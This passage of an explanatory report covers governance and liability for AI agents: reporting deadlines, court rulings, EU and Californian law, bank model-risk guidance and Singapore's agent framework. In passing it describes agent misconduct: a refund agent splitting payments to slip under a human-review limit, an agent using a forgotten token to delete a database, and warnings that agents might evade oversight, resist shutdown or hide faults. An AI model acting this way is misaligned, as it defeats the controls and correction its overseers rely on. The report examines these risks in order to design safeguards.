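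| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code of practice | Under the code, when it becomes aware that its model was involved | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Australia's data breach scheme | The organisation that holds the personal information, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | 30 days to assess a suspicion, then as soon as practicable | When it has grounds to suspect a serious breach | Since 2018 |
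| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When it discovers a critical safety incident | Since January 2026 |

Article 73 covers little for now because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR deadline is in force, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 hours.

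None of these rules clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to report sooner. The GDPR and the Australian scheme cover personal data, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any at Services Australia. Both also place the duty to report on whoever holds the data. If a European agency had suffered the same breach and lost patients' records, its 72 hours to report would probably have started only once it had confirmed OpenAI's warning, so the month OpenAI spent preparing that warning would not have counted.

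The AI Act places duties on the developer, but only for serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An unread tip does not qualify. A break-in to a government server comes closer, and the code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models before their release, except for testing in real-world conditions, and it is debatable whether the exemption covers an agent on the live internet. California's law mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

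Every deadline in the table runs from when somebody becomes aware of or suspects a problem, since nobody can report what they do not know. A company can therefore take 54 or 72 days to notice its agent's action without missing any deadline, and one that never searches its records may never have anything to report.

A firm that uses agents can set itself stricter deadlines that run from the time of the action. If it reviews its agents' records every 30 days, an action waits 15 days on average before anyone looks at it. With daily reviews, the average is half a day. Reviewing everything daily may be too expensive, but the firm could start with actions that change something outside its own systems, such as submitting forms, sending emails and making payments. Those reviews would have covered the Philadelphia tip, but they might have missed much of what happened at Services Australia, where the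 agent was mostly reading.

The firm can also send a warning before it has a full explanation. OpenAI could have reported that one of its models had found a weakness in a particular server without waiting to finish its investigation. If it had done so on August 12, Services Australia could have started repairs about a month earlier.

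## Air Canada's chatbot and later law: who is liable for what an agent does

Reporting rules determine who must disclose an agent's action, but not who must pay for the harm. The best-known decision on liability concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot only answered questions and did not act through tools. But the airline argued that it was not liable for what its software did, and a firm whose agent causes harm might try the same defence.

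### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced rate on November 17. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

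Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

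Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". That was his interpretation of the argument, though people often retell the case as if Air Canada had said outright that its chatbot was a legal person. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

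The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. It seems to be C$10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision, C$794.98 and C$845.38, add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36.

### Why the precedent is limited

The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. As Business Law Today notes, *Moffatt* is not a court decision, and other tribunals and courts do not have to follow it. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. An employee represented Air Canada, which did not file the contract terms it relied on or any information about how the chatbot worked.

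The tribunal also gave little explanation of why the airline was negligent, which the lawyer Barry Sookman regrets in his commentary on the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot regularly and corrected errors quickly might win a similar case. The decision supports the view that a firm cannot blame its software, but it does not make a firm liable for every mistake the software makes.

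### Three later rulings

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one summary contained the false claim that a publishing house ran subscription scams, and that the court granted the publisher an interim injunction. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the judges rejected Google's argument that users can check the summaries for themselves. Rivers had rejected a similar defence from Air Canada.

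A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, repeated that it was correct, and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not bind the developer, because an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's representative. Sixth Tone also reports that the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments for it.

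Both outcomes could be right because the two chatbots' situations differed. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its fares, so a customer had good reason to trust the reply. Few people would think that a general-purpose chatbot can commit its developer to paying 100,000 yuan over a campus address.

Unlike the two earlier cases, *Amazon v. Perplexity* involved software that acted for someone. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American law against unauthorised access to computers, and a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States lifted the ban. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the legal question it raises new for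 the courts.

The judges found that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person" under the statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published that analysis, points out that the ruling leaves users at legal risk. If the user is the one acting, Amazon may be able to pursue the user, for example for breaking its terms of service.

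A software trade association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association's complaint that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for what its agent does. The court refused the rehearing on September 10 and the case went back to the district court, according to Everything-PR.

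### How a principal becomes bound

Courts have an older body of law, agency law, for people who act on behalf of others. A principal is bound by what an agent agrees to if the agent had actual authority, meaning the principal had given permission, or apparent authority, meaning the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had permission. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The usual justification is that the principal chose the agent, benefits from the work and can give instructions, while an outsider cannot see what those instructions were.

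Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. Sookman cites an American case in which an insurer's computer renewed a policy and the court held the insurer to the renewal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

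It may not matter much for contracts whether a court calls the software an agent or an instrument. In an email exchange with Enman-Beech (2024) about *Moffatt*, the barrister Matthew Hoyle argued that Air Canada would have lost even if its chatbot had been a separate person. He reasoned that the airline had given the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers' questions by putting it on its website.

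The difference matters more when an agent harms somebody who has no contract with the firm. If an employee carelessly deletes a stranger's files, the employer is automatically liable for the employee's negligence. An AI agent cannot be negligent in law, so the stranger usually has to prove that the firm itself was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising the agent. A firm that took every reasonable precaution might owe nothing. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to others.

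### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing agent to buy no more than 50 chairs at a time, and the agent orders 500 at $80 each. The agent has no actual authority to place this $40,000 order. Whether the hotel has to pay depends mostly on whether the supplier could reasonably believe the agent was authorized to place it.

The supplier has a strong claim if the hotel has paid for many of the agent's earlier orders and never mentioned a limit. If the hotel had sent the supplier a signed mandate stating the limit, as Google's payment protocol allows, the supplier would have little excuse for accepting the order. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions gives the hotel no such protection. The supplier would also have a weak claim if the order was obviously absurd, such as 50,000 chairs for a hotel with 20 rooms.

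*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, argues that firms should be liable for their chatbots' promises because customers cannot tell which ones the firm has authorised. This argument is good for ordinary promises but weaker when a customer has tricked the chatbot into making an absurd offer, since that customer knows the firm has not authorised it.

A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a mistaken deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades made by programs at about 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court asked what the programmer had known when writing the programs, and let the trades stand. That approach is hard to apply to a language model because nobody writes its exact steps in advance. A court could instead ask what the firm knew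 when it deployed the agent or last had a chance to stop it.

### California removes one defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

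Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the law's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other basis for liability. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or company was at fault. In amendments of September 2025, legislators clarified which defences remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis.

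The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. A firm whose agent deletes a customer's database cannot escape liability by blaming the agent, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to search for a forgotten token and use it. This argument relies on the agent's autonomy almost as much as blaming the agent does. It might have worked before the PocketOS deletion, but each publicised incident makes it less convincing. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

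Federal officials have taken a similar position. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

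### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than AB 316 because it creates liability without negligence. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its supplier provides it commercially.

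A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. This would often be hard with an agent, but a court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for instance through an update it controls. The maker of a component, such as the model inside an agent, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

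However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not solely for professional use, and loss of data not for professional use. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its business database, and a firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier could not claim for the money. A firm that deploys an agent is not usually its manufacturer unless it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it.

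For those losses, claimants have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The duty to let a person intervene

The EU AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The EU has postponed these duties, along with other rules for high-risk systems, until at least December 2027.

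Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that uses the same underlying technology to summarise meetings. The category generally excludes agents that process invoices or write code, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to PocketOS's coding agent, even if the company had been in Europe and the duties had been in force. A firm that uses a general office agent to rank applicants moves it into the high-risk category, and may legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

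Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen, and monitoring the system continuously. Suppose a recruitment agent emails rejections to applicants and a manager reviews its decisions once a month. If the manager discovers that the agent has been rejecting everyone over 50, the firm can apologise and improve the next month's decisions, but it may already have given the jobs to other people.

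A person does not have to approve every irreversible action. Article 14 requires intervention measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and Nannini and colleagues conclude that later review is not enough if irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case the firm needs a safeguard in place before the agent acts, such as a confirmation step, a way to undo the action, or a limit on what the agent may do alone. The recruitment agent, for example, could hold its rejection emails until the manager had checked the decisions. An irreversible payment that puts only the firm's own money at risk would probably not trigger the duty.

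Nannini and colleagues add that the means of stopping an agent should be outside the model, because training may have taught the model to evade oversight. A firm that relies on a person to stop the agent also has to consider whether that person can do so in practice, since reviewers who approve long streams of actions miss most of the dangerous ones.

### Dividing one loss among five parties

Suppose a letting agency collects rent for landlords and uses an AI agent to read their emails and prepare payments. A fraudster poses as a landlord and emails new bank details. The AI agent updates the record and prepares a transfer of $90,000. An employee who has 60 requests to review that hour approves the transfer within seconds. The payment service sends the money without comparing the landlord's name with the name on the account, and nobody can recover it.

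The letting agency still owes the landlord $90,000, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt. It then has to work out whether anyone else should share the loss. The table gives each party's best argument, a hypothetical division of the loss by fault, and what each might end up paying.

| Party | What it would argue | What others would reply | Share by fault | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
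| Model developer | It supplied a general model and warned that false messages can deceive it | It knew that customers would use the model for payments | $4,500 | $0 |
| Agent vendor | Its manual told customers to confirm new bank details by phone | It could have built that check into the product | $27,000 | $12,000 |
| Letting agency | It bought a product meant for this work and had a person approve each payment | It gave one person 60 approvals an hour and ignored the manual | $36,000 | $72,000 |
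| Payment service | It carried out a correctly authorised instruction | Comparing the names would have been quick and cheap | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Employee | The screen did not show that the bank details were new, and there was no time to check | Approving payments was the employee's job | $4,500 | $0 |

The last two columns differ mainly because of contracts. Standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). The vendor in this example charges $1,000 a month, so it owes at most $12,000. A similar clause in the payment service's contract limits damages to $6,000. The letting agency has no contract with the model developer, and negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. Firms rarely sue their employees over ordinary mistakes, and some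 countries restrict such claims. The letting agency therefore bears 80% of the loss, although it had 40% of the fault.

AB 316 would change little here. In a California lawsuit, the developer, the vendor and the letting agency could not argue that the AI agent had acted autonomously, but each could still blame the others, and the limits in their contracts would still apply. Evidence of what the agent received and did would therefore matter a great deal. Solicitors Journal predicts that courts will ask what authority the firm had delegated, which actions it had technically prevented, and whether a person could really have intervened. The letting agency would struggle with the last question, because 60 approvals an hour leave one minute for each.

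The parties would do better to agree how to divide such a loss before it happens. The letting agency could negotiate a higher limit for losses from changed bank details, or require the vendor to build in the phone check. Solicitors Journal points out that contractual promises may take effect only after an agent has done the damage, so they are no substitute for such a check.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

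In the letting agency's case, nobody decided to pay a fraudster. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled its behaviour. The makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to do either, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned and the situations it is used in. If it would be unfair to blame them and meaningless to blame the machine, nobody is responsible.

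One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the result. Someone who chooses to keep a tiger cannot know whom it will bite, but many legal systems make the keeper liable without proof of carelessness. The disagreement is about whether responsibility requires control over the outcome or only over the decision to run the risk. Even if the letting agency's managers could not have predicted this email, they decided to let software change bank details.

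 Paying compensation also does not settle who deserves blame, so a gap in moral responsibility could remain after the law has divided the money.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which someone who had little control gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The employee who approved the $90,000 payment is in this position. Solicitors Journal similarly describes human approval, where intervention is practically impossible, as mostly "blame allocation to the last person shown the screen". Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that Article 14's human overseers could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically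 prevent.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits Elish's description. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. But the driver had some control over the car, and investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Blaming the driver was defensible, but it did not address Uber's part in the crash.

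The obvious way to fill the responsibility gap Matthias describes is to require an employee to approve each action. But if the employee cannot examine the actions properly, the firm has filled the gap only on paper and created the crumple zone that Elish worries about. It would be fairer to hold the employee responsible for decisions they had the time, information and authority to make, and the managers responsible for the workload.

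### Whether liability can deter an agent

An employee tempted to skip a check knows they could be fired for it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that nothing equivalent influences an AI agent's choices, because it has no career to protect. An agent might predict that a shortcut will cause trouble and still take it if its task rewards finishing quickly. Penalties might work on agents with a stake in their own survival, but DeBardeleben warns that such agents could also resist shutdown or hide their faults.

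The natural reply is that the law can deter the firm instead of the agent. Nobody tries to punish an autopilot, yet manufacturers and airlines still have strong reasons to make it safe. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but adds that fear of liability has to lead the firm to put an actual control in place before the agent acts, such as a narrower permission or an independent check. Otherwise, the firm is penalized only after the damage is done.

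Whether a firm adds that control depends partly on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose the letting agency could hire someone to phone landlords about new bank details for $8,000 a year, and this would reduce the yearly chance of a $90,000 fraud from 20% to 5%. The check would prevent an expected loss of $13,500 a year (0.15 × $90,000). The agency bears $72,000 of each fraud, so it would save an expected $10,800 a year and has good reason to pay $8,000 for the check.

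The vendor might be able to build the same protection into its product for $3,000 a year per customer, which would be cheaper overall. But its liability is limited to $12,000, so the protection would save it only $1,800 (0.15 × $12,000), and it has no financial reason to add it. The letting agency could offer to pay the $3,000, but only if it knows about the weakness and the possible remedy. The vendor is more likely to know about both.

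Deterrence also depends on whether anyone discovers the harm and traces it to the firm. The letting agency will hear from a landlord who has not received $90,000, but the Philadelphia police would probably never have learned where their false tip came from if Anthropic had not told them. If only one in ten such harms is traced to the firm, a firm that considers only its own costs will treat each one as if it cost a tenth as much.

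## Bank rules and Singapore's framework: fitting agents into a firm's risk controls

Liability gives a firm a reason to control its agents, but the firm must work out how. Since 2011, American banks have had official guidance on the related problem of how far to rely on a statistical model. In 2026, Singapore published a framework specifically for agents. A bank that wants an agent to issue refunds could draw on both, but it would have to decide for itself how quickly it needs to catch a mistake.

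### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

Banks use models to estimate things like how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number.

Under this approach, a bank keeps an inventory of its models and validates each one, normally before first use. Validation means checking that the method makes sense and that the model's estimates match what later happens. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 400 do, the bank may need to adjust or replace it. The bank monitors its models by repeating such comparisons as customers and markets change. The bank also needs "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts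 who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all these practices but lets banks apply them less strictly to less important models. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

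### Whether the bank guidance covers agents

A footnote in the April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, repeats the exclusion in its main text. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are still subject to the risk management that regulators expect of banks in general.

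The exclusion can leave part of a single decision outside the guidance. If a conventional model estimates the chance that a refund claim is fraudulent, and an agent uses that estimate to decide whether to pay, the guidance covers the estimate but not the agent.

In April the regulators also promised to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists no such request. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's spring assessment that banks may consider expanding their use of agents "for material financial decisions", so banks may already have been giving agents more authority by December.

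On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

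Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's permissions among the factors a bank may consider. A bank may also write down which actions an agent is allowed and forbidden to take, and test whether it can suspend the agent and recover. The framework shows banks what an OCC examiner may ask about, but imposes no new requirements.

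### What validation misses when a system chooses its own actions

The April guidance defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A model that predicts loan defaults may give a bad estimate, but it cannot take actions. An agent with the right tools might do something like open a second account in response to a difficult borrower.

Suppose a bank tests its refund agent on 10,000 old complaints and finds that it almost always chooses the same amount as experienced staff. The bank then deploys it with a limit of $100 per refund, so that larger claims go to a person. A customer is owed $180, and the agent issues one refund of $100 and another of $80. Both refunds are within the limit and the total is correct, but the agent has bypassed the human review that the limit was meant to trigger. The test would not have revealed this if it compared only the amounts.

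Testing the agent on more complaints helps only to a limited extent. If the agent has 12 tools and takes five steps, there are 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences of tools, before counting different amounts and accounts. Ten thousand tests could cover at most about 4% of them. Most sequences are pointless and the agent will never try them, but the bank cannot be sure in advance which ones the agent will try.

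Comparing outcomes with expectations also works less well for refunds than for loans. A default shows up in the bank's accounts, but a customer who is refunded $40 too much may not report it. If the bank judges the agent by the number of complaints, an agent that overpays every customer will get a very good rating.

The practices in the guidance are still useful if the bank applies them to the agent's powers as well as its answers. The inventory would list each of the agent's tools and limits, since adding a payment tool to the same language model changes the risk. An independent challenger would spend less time checking typical refunds and more time trying to make the agent exceed its authority.

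### Singapore's four areas

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework covers limiting risk in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and telling users what they need to know. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

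Limiting risk starts with deciding whether to use an agent, since a fixed program may do the job better. IMDA asks how likely an error is and how bad it would be, which depends partly on whether it can be reversed. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but a change that leads to a contract or sale is harder to reverse. The firm then restricts the agent's tools and data, preferably with software that blocks an action rather than an instruction telling the agent to avoid it.

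In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. A separate hardware system blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The ceiling would not stop the agent from paying two employees each other's salaries, so the company also needs its check of account details.

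Another case study shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos, a software company, sorts requests to its IT department into three tiers. An agent handles the 60% that the company considers low in severity and fully reversible, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

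The approach is sensible, but a password reset is not always fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again, but the impostor may already have copied confidential files. An audit of sampled requests might miss that one, and would come too late to stop the copying. Dayos would do better to classify a reset by what the account can access.

IMDA wants firms to establish accountability by assigning duties to their leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and by setting out suppliers' duties in contracts. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. If a sub-agent's record lists only another agent, an investigator has to follow the chain back to a person, so a bank would do better to record the responsible department for every agent.

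IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority be temporary and, in general, non-transferable. A sub-agent would then need its own grant of authority rather than borrowing its orchestrator's. An agent acting for an employee should not receive more authority than that employee has. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates its own sub-agents.

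IMDA recommends human approval, among other safeguards, for irreversible actions, and it lists making payments as an example of such an action. Read strictly, that would cover every refund. But IMDA also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount, and it accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do. It suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent. A bank could also plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

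The technical advice covers testing, release and operation. A firm should test complete workflows repeatedly, including the agent's choice of tools, and then release the agent gradually. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. After release, the firm needs alerts, logs that nobody can delete, and a way to halt the agent. Replacing the underlying model may require a full new review, because a small change can have large effects elsewhere.

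Finally, users need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need enough practice to do the job themselves, because a firm cannot easily switch off its refund agent if its staff have forgotten how to issue refunds.

### A risk-register entry for a refund agent

A risk register lists a firm's risks and who controls them. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 card-fee refund requests a day, averaging $40 each. If staff spent two minutes reviewing each request, they would need 67 hours a day, so the bank lets an agent decide the small ones. The bank is willing to lose up to $10,000 in one incident.

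| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card services, who answers to the board for the agent's refunds |
| Permitted acts | Read the customer's fee history; refund a listed fee to the account that paid it; pass the case to a person. The software refuses everything else, including creating sub-agents |
| Limits | $100 per customer per month; 5 refunds a minute; $100,000 a day |
| Reversibility | Compensable: the bank can take a mistaken refund back, but the customer may have spent it |
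| Maximum detection time | 15 minutes for a sudden surge; one working day for a pattern of small overpayments |
| Stop authority | Any card services shift supervisor or the IT duty officer, without asking anyone else |
| Test | Every month, staff start a false surge in a test copy and time the shutdown; testers also try to get the agent past its limits |

The 15 minutes for detection come from the $10,000 loss the bank will accept. At worst, the agent could pay out $500 a minute (5 × $100), so it would reach that loss in 20 minutes. If the supervisor needs four minutes to decide and the shutdown takes one, 15 minutes remain for detection. Doubling the permitted rate would cut the 20 minutes to 10 and leave only five for detection, so the bank cannot raise one limit without checking the others.

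A surge alarm would miss an agent that overpays one customer in 20 by $10. That costs about $1,000 a day and looks like ordinary business, but it would use up the $10,000 in ten days. To find it, staff could check 60 randomly chosen refunds every day. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The monthly limit per customer prevents the agent from splitting a $180 refund into two payments on the same day. Nothing in the table prevents the agent from wrongly refusing a refund. A wrongful refusal costs the bank nothing at first, so a register that includes only the bank's losses would omit it. The daily sample should include refusals too.

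The bank also has to check whether the refund agent conflicts with its other agents. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent, which protects revenue, blocks the larger ones. A customer could then be promised a refund that never arrives. The head of card services needs authority over both agents, or a rule about which agent's decision is final.

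Supervisors who have the power to stop the agent may still not use it. If a person needs six minutes per refund, 2,000 requests take 200 hours, or a full working day for 25 people. A supervisor who knows that nobody can take over the queue will hesitate, as Knight Capital's staff may have done before disconnecting a router that customers depended on. The decision would be easier if the bank could keep a reduced service running, for example by stopping payments but letting the agent continue to collect customers' documents.

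Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and those on the open internet, with no central authority. This entry assumes that the bank governs every agent. If shops' own agents began submitting refund claims, the bank would need an agreement with the shops about who halts what.

It is hard to know how many firms could fill in such an entry truthfully. Elsayed and Jones's survey shows that executives value audit trails, but it doesn't show whether each agent has a named owner or whether anyone can stop it. IMDA's case studies give more detail. For example, PwC Singapore assigns one owner to its report-drafting system and makes separate teams responsible for risk advice, development and review. But the case studies cover only companies willing to publish their arrangements, and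 the companies wrote the descriptions themselves. Timing how long a firm takes to shut down an agent would give better evidence than any executive's answer to a questionnaire.

### Two agents with the same score

A firm with hundreds of agents may want to rank them with a single number. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint textbook, offer an equation for the harm to expect from an autonomous action:

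expected harm = failure probability × exposure × authority × propagation

Exposure can be the money at stake. The book treats authority as the agent's rights to see data, draw inferences from it, use tools and take actions. Propagation is the spread of a failure from one part of a system to others. A firm must quantify authority and propagation before it can multiply by them.

Suppose the bank compares its refund agent with one that transfers money to accounts at other banks. Refunds stay pending overnight, so the bank can cancel them. Authority runs from 0 to 1, and a propagation of 2 means that one failure typically doubles the original loss. All the numbers are hypothetical.

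| | Refund agent | Transfer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per month | 2% | 2% |
| Exposure | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Authority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Propagation | 2 | 2 |
| Score | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Typical detection time | 15 minutes | 3 days |
| Chance of detection in time to act | 90% | 20% |
| Share recovered if detected in time | 100% | 50% |
| Expected loss after recovery | $100 | $900 |

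The last row adjusts the score for recoverability, as Nagaraj and Lee do. The bank fails to recover 10% of the refund agent's losses and 90% of the transfer agent's, so the transfer agent should cost the bank nine times as much, even though the rule gives both agents the same score.

The rule would give the two agents different scores if exposure counted only money the bank cannot recover, or if slow detection raised propagation. But if one department adjusts exposure for recovery and another does not, their scores are no longer comparable, and nobody reading the register can tell. Separate columns for reversibility and detection time avoid this problem. They also show that the bank could improve the transfer agent most by noticing its errors sooner or delaying its payments.

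Authority and exposure can also count the same thing twice. Halving a spending limit reduces both, so the score may fall to a quarter although the possible loss has only halved. The score is even less meaningful if a firm rates each factor from 1 to 5, because a 4 for authority is not necessarily twice as dangerous as a 2. A firm can use such a score to help decide which agents to examine first, but not to determine how much authority is safe.

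### Insurance and certification

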